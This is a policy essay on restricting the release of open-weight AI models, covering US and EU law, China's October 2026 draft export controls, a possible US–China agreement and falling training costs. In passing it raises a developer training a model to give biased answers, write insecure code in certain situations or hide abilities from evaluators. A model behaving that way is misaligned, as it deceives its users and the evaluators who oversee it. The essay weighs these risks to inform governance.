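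Governments could also restrict access to models through hosting sites and cloud companies. MacCarthy's proposed ban relies on this approach, though it would not affect saved copies or foreign sites. Governments could also make cloud companies check who their customers are and what they are running. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report some foreign customers, but it never took effect.

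Export controls also leave a gap at home because they restrict what goes to foreigners. An American criminal using an American copy of a model may not be breaking any export rule. Just Security makes this point about controls on open models generally, and adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would remove most of the benefit of openness. A rule against publication avoids the gap because it keeps the weights from both domestic and foreign users.

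### Bans on using Chinese models

Most American proposals about Chinese models would limit who may use them in the United States. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress that June, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and several other countries, with some exceptions.

These bans mainly address risks to the model's users, whereas restricting release is meant to stop criminals from using the model to attack others, such as hospitals. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to servers in China, where the government may be able to obtain it. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers sends nothing to China, but it might still worry that the developer had trained the model to give biased answers or write insecure code in certain situations. Avoiding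 the model would be a reasonable precaution.

The administration has reportedly considered going further. Sharma lists three options: putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, making American companies that host their models legally liable, and imposing sanctions. Americans need a licence to export to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not in itself forbid anyone to download Kimi K3. Liability would probably have the most immediate effect, because large cloud companies would drop the models to avoid lawsuits.

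Sanctions could bar Americans from dealing with the developers, but they might not cover the weights. The law behind most US sanctions does not let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic's models and their answers arguably fall into this category, and the argument seems at least as strong for weights that a developer gives away.

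Even a complete American ban on Chinese models would affect their spread mostly indirectly, since people elsewhere could still download them. Chinese developers might earn less from American customers and have less to spend on the next model, or they might agree to safety tests in return for access to the market. MacCarthy favours the second approach and would require all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, to meet American safety requirements to gain access. That gives Chinese developers a reason to comply, which a ban based only on nationality does not.

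### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats open models more leniently than closed ones unless they are very capable. A developer that publishes a model's weights and basic information about it under a free licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and customers. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

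The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the old American threshold. Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below the EU threshold. But the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, so using less compute does not guarantee the exemption.

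The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice should often come before the model is finished. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open models because it may be harder to make a developer comply once the weights are published.

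The developer must then do four things:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce any systemic risks to the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties apply to both open and closed models, but the risks of an open model are much harder to reduce because users can remove most safeguards. If a developer finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and has no safeguard that would still work after publication, the only way to reduce the risk enough may be to keep the weights private. This follows from the general duty, though the Act doesn't state it outright, and a developer might disagree about how much reduction is enough.

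A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to send the Commission a safety report before putting a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. Meta, which had released more prominent open models than any other American company, refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act but can show that it does in another way.

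The developer makes the first judgement under both the Act and the code, and no European official has to approve a release. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million, which would be a serious penalty for a start-up.

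The Commission began looking at frontier models before it had these powers. PPC Land reports that on 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Access by agreement works well when a company is willing, but a developer that intends to publish over the Commission's objections has little reason to offer access.

### Market access and worldwide publication

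The EU AI Act applies to any developer that supplies a model to the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. Putting weights on a website that Europeans can use generally counts as supplying the model. A Chinese developer that uploads a model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties as a French one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

A developer can avoid the European market and still publish to the rest of the world. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not grant rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but the files are on the internet, so a European who ignores the licence can easily obtain them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that second company takes on the developer's duties. This protects European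 customers of law-abiding businesses, but it does not stop an attacker in another region from using the model against a European bank.

Withdrawal has the same limit. The Commission could force a developer to stop offering a model in Europe, but a recall would do little about files that people have already copied. The Commission would also have struggled to act before Kimi K3's release, because it had only eleven days after the announcement to test the model, discuss its concerns with the developer and issue a request. Özcan and colleagues judged in July 2025 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of advanced open models, and the Commission's new powers only partly address that criticism.

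The Act could still influence what developers publish worldwide. Anyone can download the same file, so a company that wants European customers may find it simpler to test a single version and make it safe enough for Europe than to maintain two versions. This seems most likely for companies that do a lot of business in Europe. A developer with few European customers could exclude the region, or ignore the Act and risk a fine that the EU might find hard to collect.

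The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, much like the American export rules, exempts most software and technology in the public domain. National governments have some powers of their own over exports that threaten public security, and France might try to use them if the French company Mistral planned to publish a dangerous model. Mistral could reply, as an American company could to a letter from the US government, that export controls were never meant to cover publication.

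## Whether China would restrict its own open models, alone or with the United States

Neither American nor European law can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model to most of the world. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a release restriction without China would achieve little. The Chinese government could restrict releases but so far has chosen not to. In October 2026 it proposed export rules that would require a company to get a licence before publishing the weights of a powerful new model, but it promised to grant those licences automatically.

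### Why Chinese companies publish

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022. In October, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment. In November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Chinese commentators asked why breakthroughs were happening elsewhere when their government had announced a national AI plan five years earlier.

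The shortage of chips still gives companies a reason to publish their models' weights. A company that offers hosted access has to run the model for every user, and Webster notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to do this while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other people supply the chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to such constraints. It cites leading Chinese AI founders who think the shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States, though founders who want more chips have some reason to stress it.

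Releasing models openly also brings start-ups attention, which helps them attract investors and staff. Revenue is less certain, and Webster says only that open models may still lead to it.

The Chinese government also benefits from open models. DeepSeek's first famous release showed that China was not as far behind as the world had thought, and probably surprised many Chinese officials as well. Foreign businesses now build on Chinese models, and Webster suggests they may think better of China as a result and buy more from its cloud companies. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices American companies charge for hosted access, which gives China a way to respond to the chip controls.

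Chinese developers get most of these benefits because they are behind or short of chips. A company with the world's best model and plenty of computing power would probably earn more by selling hosted access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. China's enthusiasm for open weights could therefore fade as its developers catch up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has swung between promoting AI and controlling it since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's economy and its technological position relative to others. If that pattern holds, the rules will tighten as the leadership grows more confident about both. American chip controls may be keeping Chinese developers behind while giving them more reason to release their model weights.

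### What might persuade Beijing to stop

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers interpreted this as a decision to keep releasing open models whatever the risk.

Webster thinks they misread the speech. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Webster's view that Beijing is still undecided is more convincing than the alternative, because a speech that endorses both openness and security gives little sign of what officials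 will do when the two conflict.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to evade censorship, though foreigners often speculate that it will. Chinese internet users must pass several layers of identity checks before they can reach a large audience, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware that costs millions of dollars. Smaller models need much less hardware, but a dissident who has one still needs a way to reach a large audience.

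Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger, since criminals anywhere could use a Chinese model against Chinese banks and hospitals. Webster notes that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not see any of them as an unacceptable risk. That inference assumes somebody in government had assessed the models before their release. Webster also cites a joint American and British assessment that rated the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models as significantly behind, but RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. If RANE is right, Beijing tolerates more risk than the joint assessment suggests.

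Chinese officials also worry about losing technology to foreign companies, as they did when Meta tried to buy the start-up Manus. This worry gives them less reason to restrict open weights than it may seem, because a developer that publishes a model has already given the weights away. It can still lose its staff, training data and methods.

### The talks of summer 2026

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and officials consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE adds that officials considered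 restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law.

People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Moonshot published Kimi K3 during the talks, and the government allowed it.

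By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was converging on three tiers. Developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be for domestic use only. The top tier would in practice have ended open release for those models, since a company cannot publish weights on the internet for Chinese users alone. The rules the government proposed in October restrict open weights much less.

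### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (the prohibited list) or may export only with a licence (the restricted list). On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Fourteen would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list.

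The prohibited AI technologies include large models trained on China's "core data", the category the government considers most sensitive for national security. The list also covers high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it. The ministry explained in published answers to reporters that terrorists or other malicious groups could use such malicious-code tools against critical systems (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

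The restricted list covers AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, several kinds of chip design, and technology for linking clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips. It also covers models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the detailed thresholds. For example, an agent is restricted if it can split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them.

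Any other large model goes on the restricted list if it meets one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in the Biden administration's withdrawn rule and ten times the European Union's. The parameter test will restrict many models trained with far less compute than that, because large models often use only a small share of their parameters for each token. For example, a model might have 2 trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them per token, and be trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training it takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its size.

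The ranking test comes closest to measuring danger because it is based on what a model can do. But it is relative, so the list always has ten models, however dangerous models are overall. A model also drops off once ten better ones exist, even if nobody has fixed the software it can attack.

Rong lists four released models that would meet a test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. However, the rules exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Anyone can download Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a version of Qwen3.8-Max, so only ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private, would face controls.

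Even ERNIE 5.0 would face them only if Baidu transferred the technology abroad. The ministry's central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, and its answers depend on the route:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | Nothing |
| A lightweight version running on the user's device | Nothing |
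| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| Other local installation abroad | A licence |
| Publication of a new model's weights | An automatic licence |
| Further copying of weights that are already public | Nothing |
| Sale of the technology to a foreign company | A licence |

The ministry says that with automatic licences a company can in effect export as soon as it has reported. The government would therefore learn about an open release beforehand but would have no evident opportunity to refuse it. The Chinese draft is clearer than American law about whether uploading weights is an export. It treats a new upload as an export and exempts only weights that are already public, whereas under American law a company could argue that uploading weights is not a controlled export.

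The automatic licence should not help a developer whose model is on the prohibited list, since companies cannot export those technologies even with a licence. A company that trained a model on core data could not publish it. The item on malicious code is harder to interpret, because any strong programming model can write some malware. If officials read the item to cover general models with this ability, they could forbid developers to publish the most dangerous ones without a new rule. The ministry has stressed that the controls are narrow and mostly tied to technical indicators, which suggests that it does not intend to read the item that broadly.

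### Registration, and the first two companies through it

The October text was a draft, open for public comment until 15 November, and the ministries could change the thresholds before adopting it. One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export a listed technology, and must also register exports they have begun but not completed. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for foreign use, or comes under a foreign owner's control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

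The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected value of the export. These fields suit the sale of a factory process much better than an upload, which has no single recipient or destination.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It reported that both companies had registered smoothly and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates this as the companies obtaining open-source and licensing "rights", which sounds more like official permission than the Chinese does. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters.

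The account wanted to reassure businesses, so it had reason to choose companies that had no trouble. Still, two prominent developers seem to have got through in days, which leaves little time for a serious safety review. Two lawyers who joined discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had revised the technical criteria over several months as the industry changed, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. That may help explain why open release ended up so lightly regulated.

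### Safety, industry or bargaining power

The ministry's first listed reason for the AI controls is to keep AI safe and controllable. The ban on exporting malware technology and the restrictions on tools for finding vulnerabilities support that explanation. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a Chinese industry researcher, calling the listing of some AI technologies a new way to prevent proliferation.

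For large models, though, the controls are poorly suited to stopping criminals, who are much more likely to download a model than to buy its developer. A foreign company needs the government's consent to buy a Chinese developer's technology, but anyone can download the weights once the developer publishes them under an automatic licence.

The pattern makes more sense as industrial policy. The same announcement restricts solar technology, in which China has a large lead and there is little worry about criminals. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly attributes the addition of several battery technologies in the catalogue's previous revision, in July 2025, to China's confidence that it led the world in them. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating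 the list would help to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Rong traces the AI controls largely to the Manus affair, which ended in August 2026 when Manus announced that it had abandoned the sale to Meta and was independent again.

The controls also give China leverage. Rong describes an export list as a bargaining chip in negotiations between governments over AI. Yuyuan Tantian hopes that other countries will come to accept Chinese standards, which it contrasts with an American habit of sorting countries into camps. The contrast is weaker than the account suggests, because the draft promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear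 that it can.

The three motives overlap, and officials in different ministries may weigh them differently. Judging by the draft, protecting Chinese technology and data comes first, and preventing misuse matters mainly for a few specialised hacking tools. For open weights, the announcement is best seen as a legal mechanism that the government has created but not activated.

### Turning the draft into half of a joint restriction

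With a small change, the Chinese government could require an ordinary licence, with a safety review, to publish any model that met an agreed test. Developers would already be used to reporting their releases, and the ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. The three existing tests would need revising, because a model can be large or highly ranked without being dangerous, and a smaller one could be excellent at hacking.

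The draft's industrial provisions would help too. If China forbade a company to publish a model at home, the company could try to sell the weights to a foreign partner, which would then publish them. The provisions' controls on sales, foreign licensing and changes of ownership would block that route, even though they seem to have been written with Meta in mind.

China might restrict its open models without the United States, most likely to keep a technological lead. This would sharply reduce the supply of open models at first. But American advocates of open models already want the US government to help developers replace Chinese ones, and a Chinese withdrawal would give those developers a much larger market. A restriction by China alone would then have the same weakness as one by the United States alone, because developers in the other country could replace the withdrawn models.

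One American idea might link the two countries' rules without a treaty. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026) discusses a July 2026 Washington Post report that American officials and companies were exploring a simpler release process for American models no more capable than the leading Chinese open models. According to the article, the public evidence does not support stronger claims, such as that American models would be barred from surpassing Chinese ones.

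If the United States adopted such a line and seriously reviewed everything above it, a Chinese restriction would keep the line from rising and slow American releases as well. Each stronger Chinese release would let more American models through. China would in effect decide how capable open models could become in both countries. American officials may not like that, but roughly the same thing already happens when a regulator judges each release by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

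China would give up more than the United States under a negotiated restriction. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so they would lose little and might win customers from Chinese competitors. China would lose a source of prestige and its least expensive way to compete with those companies. In the earlier example of a government choosing between successful containment and publication, China probably values publication more than the United States does. Even if the two governments trusted each other, the United States might therefore have to offer China something in return.

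The obvious offer for the United States to make is looser chip controls. These would compensate Chinese developers, who could use the extra chips to serve foreign customers themselves and would have less need to publish their models. But the United States would be giving up a lot. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, and more chips would help Chinese developers build stronger models, including for the army. A smaller concession would be to drop the threatened sanctions on Chinese developers and let models that pass an agreed test be sold freely in the United States.

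China would also gain some security from a deal. American companies publish capable models too, and a dangerous one could do as much damage in China as in the United States. If Beijing came to fear an attack that used such a model, it would demand less in return for restricting its own.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. A month later, while answering questions about the export controls, China's commerce ministry offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and of people losing control of it.

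These steps show that the two governments can discuss AI risks while competing, but they are weaker evidence that either would restrict its companies. Each government already has good reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, so it gives up little by promising to. A dialogue and an incident channel do not require any developer to change its plans. But if China restricted open releases, its companies would immediately lose customers and influence.

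The new dialogue could still help prepare for an agreement by hosting the technical working group that Loke and Casper proposed. The group could compare how each country tests models and try to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish. If the two countries waited until a dangerous model was about to be released, they would have only a few days to settle both what counts as too dangerous and what each country must do about it.

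The incident channel could also carry advance notice of releases. The American government had some warning of Kimi K3's release only because Moonshot chose to announce the model first. With registration, the Chinese government should know about such releases in advance and could tell the United States. The United States has less to offer in return, because its voluntary testing programme seems to leave out open models. It would need to require developers to report planned releases before it could promise China the same notice.

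### How each side could check the other

Since open publication is visible, each government could simply watch the main model-sharing sites and download anything new from the other's developers.

It would then have to decide whether the model broke the agreement, and some of the three criteria in the Chinese draft are easier for an outsider to apply than others. Anyone with the files can count the parameters exactly. Training compute is much harder to check, because the weights don't record the number of training tokens and the developer could understate it. A ranking is easy to look up, but it may change with the choice of tests, so the governments would have to agree on those beforehand.

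A test of dangerous abilities would be more useful than any of these, and both countries could run one. Yuyuan Tantian argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, while evaluating its safety takes far fewer, so a country does not have to lead in AI to judge other countries' models. This is broadly right for open-weight models, though evaluators would also have to fine-tune each model before testing it, since a developer could train it to hide an ability that users would later recover.

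All of this happens after publication, too late to prevent a violation. Before publication, each government would mostly have to rely on the other's test results. If each had a long record of repeating the other's tests and getting the same results, it would have some reason to trust new results, though less reason when the other government badly wanted to release the model.

Evaluators from one country could test an especially worrying model on a secure machine in the other, without taking the weights home. They would still learn something about a rival's best technology, so both governments would probably resist such tests. China's has just proposed tighter control over transfers of such technology.

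A leak would be the hardest case. If the weights of a Chinese model appeared anonymously, American investigators might be able to identify it by sending the same requests to the leaked copy and the company's hosted version and comparing the answers. The comparison could show whose model it was, but not who had released it or whether the government had approved. If China made leaks a national security offence, the United States could at least see whether the authorities investigated and prosecuted anyone. But a prosecution would not prove that the government was uninvolved, because it could have staged the trial to hide its own role.

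## How many countries can produce near-frontier models, and how falling costs change the number

An agreement between the United States and China would cover every developer known to have a near-frontier model. Companies in several other countries are further behind, but the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls severalfold each year. The United States and China could therefore stay ahead for a long time while more countries became able to train and publish models as capable as those that worry governments now.

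### The count in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The four top-ranked large open-weight models are all Chinese, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

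Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list is not a census, and models can qualify by being historically important or widely cited, as well as by being capable. South Korea's third place is good evidence of an active industry but shows little about how close that industry is to the frontier.

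Evidence on ability is thinner outside the two leading countries:

- France has Mistral. Its Mistral Large 4 scores 26 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' main index, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka records, with only 13 in science. A rough conversion of test scores into dates put Mistral about 18 months behind the leaders in February 2026, compared with less than five months in July 2024.
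- South Korea has several developers, including LG, which made four of its five notable models in 2025, SK Telecom and Naver. The government runs a competition to build national models. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that five of the eight Korean models on Stanford's updated list came out of that project.
- The United Arab Emirates has the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Artificial Analysis' *All indexes* ranks its K2 Think V2 among the most open models anywhere, because the institute also shares training data. That is a score for openness and not for ability.
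- Canada has Cohere. Its Command A+ is among the quickest models to respond on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, but the most capable models there come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Japan and India have developers too, but neither country appears in the AI Index's chart for 2025, which shows only selected places. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis' rankings, names France, South Korea and the Emirates as the notable contributors after the two leaders.

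A country can have enough chips for a strong model without being able to make one. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model, took almost the same amount, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

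Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch AI lists its models as American because Google owns the company. Britain has legal authority over many of the people who build some of the world's best models, but probably not over Google's decision to publish one. An agreement would be safer with Britain in it, and Britain would probably be easy to recruit because it is a close American ally.

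How many countries count depends on where the restriction draws its line:

| Models the restriction covers | Countries with a developer able to make one |
|---|---|
| The most capable in the world | United States |
| Up to a year behind | United States and China |
| Up to two years behind | Also France, probably South Korea, perhaps the Emirates and Canada |
| As capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 was in August 2025 | A similar list now, and a longer one each year |

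The third row is partly guesswork, since nobody has measured the Korean, Emirati and Canadian models as carefully as the American and Chinese ones. The last row matters most for a release restriction. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a better one appears, so the number of countries able to make one only grows.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

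Suppose that training a model to a certain level costs C0 dollars today and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it will cost

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the cost falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $11 million in two years and $3.7 million in three. Today only a large company or a government could easily pay for it, but in three years a well-funded start-up could.

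Costs have fallen partly because computing is cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Costs have also fallen because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

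The two factors multiply, because a developer needs fewer operations and pays less for each. For image recognition, this means that costs fall by a factor of about 3.5 a year (1.4 × 2.5), which is close to the recorded fall. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Language models seem to have become cheaper at a similar rate at first. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

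Better data also makes training cheaper. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, but now they filter it, remove duplicates and add examples aimed at the skills they want. According to Stanford HAI's survey, such work on data allowed OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model, to match xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers also trained it on outputs from other models, which can cut the cost several times further.

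Newcomers also benefit from cost savings because the methods behind them spread. Developers publish papers, researchers change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months.

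A release restriction would slow the spread of methods a little, because rivals can study the design of a published model. But developers could still publish papers on how they trained their models. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading companies had already become reluctant to share methods by 2023, for commercial reasons. Chinese developers have been much more open about theirs. To slow the spread further, a government would have to restrict scientific papers, which is far more intrusive than restricting weights and would be much harder to defend in an American court.

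### How fast the cost falls

Most researchers who estimate g measure training compute rather than dollars, so cheaper chips reduce costs further than their figures show. The lower estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three from different sources, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all between about three and four times a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the price of running models instead of training compute. It found that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms.

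Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a common scale and looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its main method suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of six each year, and direct comparison of models gives a factor of about ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far. One way of averaging its results gives a factor of 60 a year, and the median is 16. Its overall guess is 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

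Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and settles on ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, worked on some of them and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The range makes an enormous difference to a capability that costs $100 million today:

| Yearly fall (g) | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
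|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 50 | $2 million | $40,000 | $800 |

The rate in the bottom row is hard to believe. If it were right, a hobbyist could soon train a model that had cost a large company $100 million three years earlier, and nothing like that has happened. A rate that high might hold for a few months after a breakthrough, but surely not for years.

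Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different models. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Ten months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.7, which scored slightly higher and took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7.5 times less, which is a fall of about 11 times a year. But if the comparison starts with Grok 4, which used a speculative 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched it within seven months with 86 times less, a fall of about 3,000 times a year. The most likely explanation is that xAI used far more compute than it needed to, and commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised the same worry about estimates that begin with Grok.

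Developers also sometimes tune a model to do well on popular tests, so it may match an older model's scores without being as useful. The statistical studies usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, or the least, the estimates will be wrong. Ho concedes that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower than one of his papers found.

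Researchers disagree about whether small developers benefit from falling costs at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new designs at several scales and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat its predecessor by a wider margin as compute increased. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The study attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data.

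If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from larger training runs making fuller use of a few old ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from this that the gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. That would favor a small group of developer states, because a newcomer with few chips would get less from each new method than the leaders do. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. It also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

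The most relevant estimates for a release restriction are those that track the cheapest model to reach each capability level, because they describe what a newcomer would do. These estimates also show the fastest fall in costs. A government planning a restriction should probably treat a threefold fall each year as the slow case and a tenfold fall as quite likely.

### Leaders pull ahead while others catch up

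According to Pilz and colleagues, an improvement in efficiency has two effects at once. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The "performance effect" moves the developers who spend the most further ahead, because the same amount of money buys better performance.

A country can fall further behind the leader and become more dangerous at the same time. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 2.4 times a year. As a rough example, suppose a follower keeps spending $50 million on each run, a tenth of what the leader spent in 2025, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3). After about two years, the follower will be able to do everything the leader could do in 2025. By then the leader will be spending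 about $3 billion on a run, so the gap in spending will have grown from ten times to sixty, and a ranking would show the follower losing ground.

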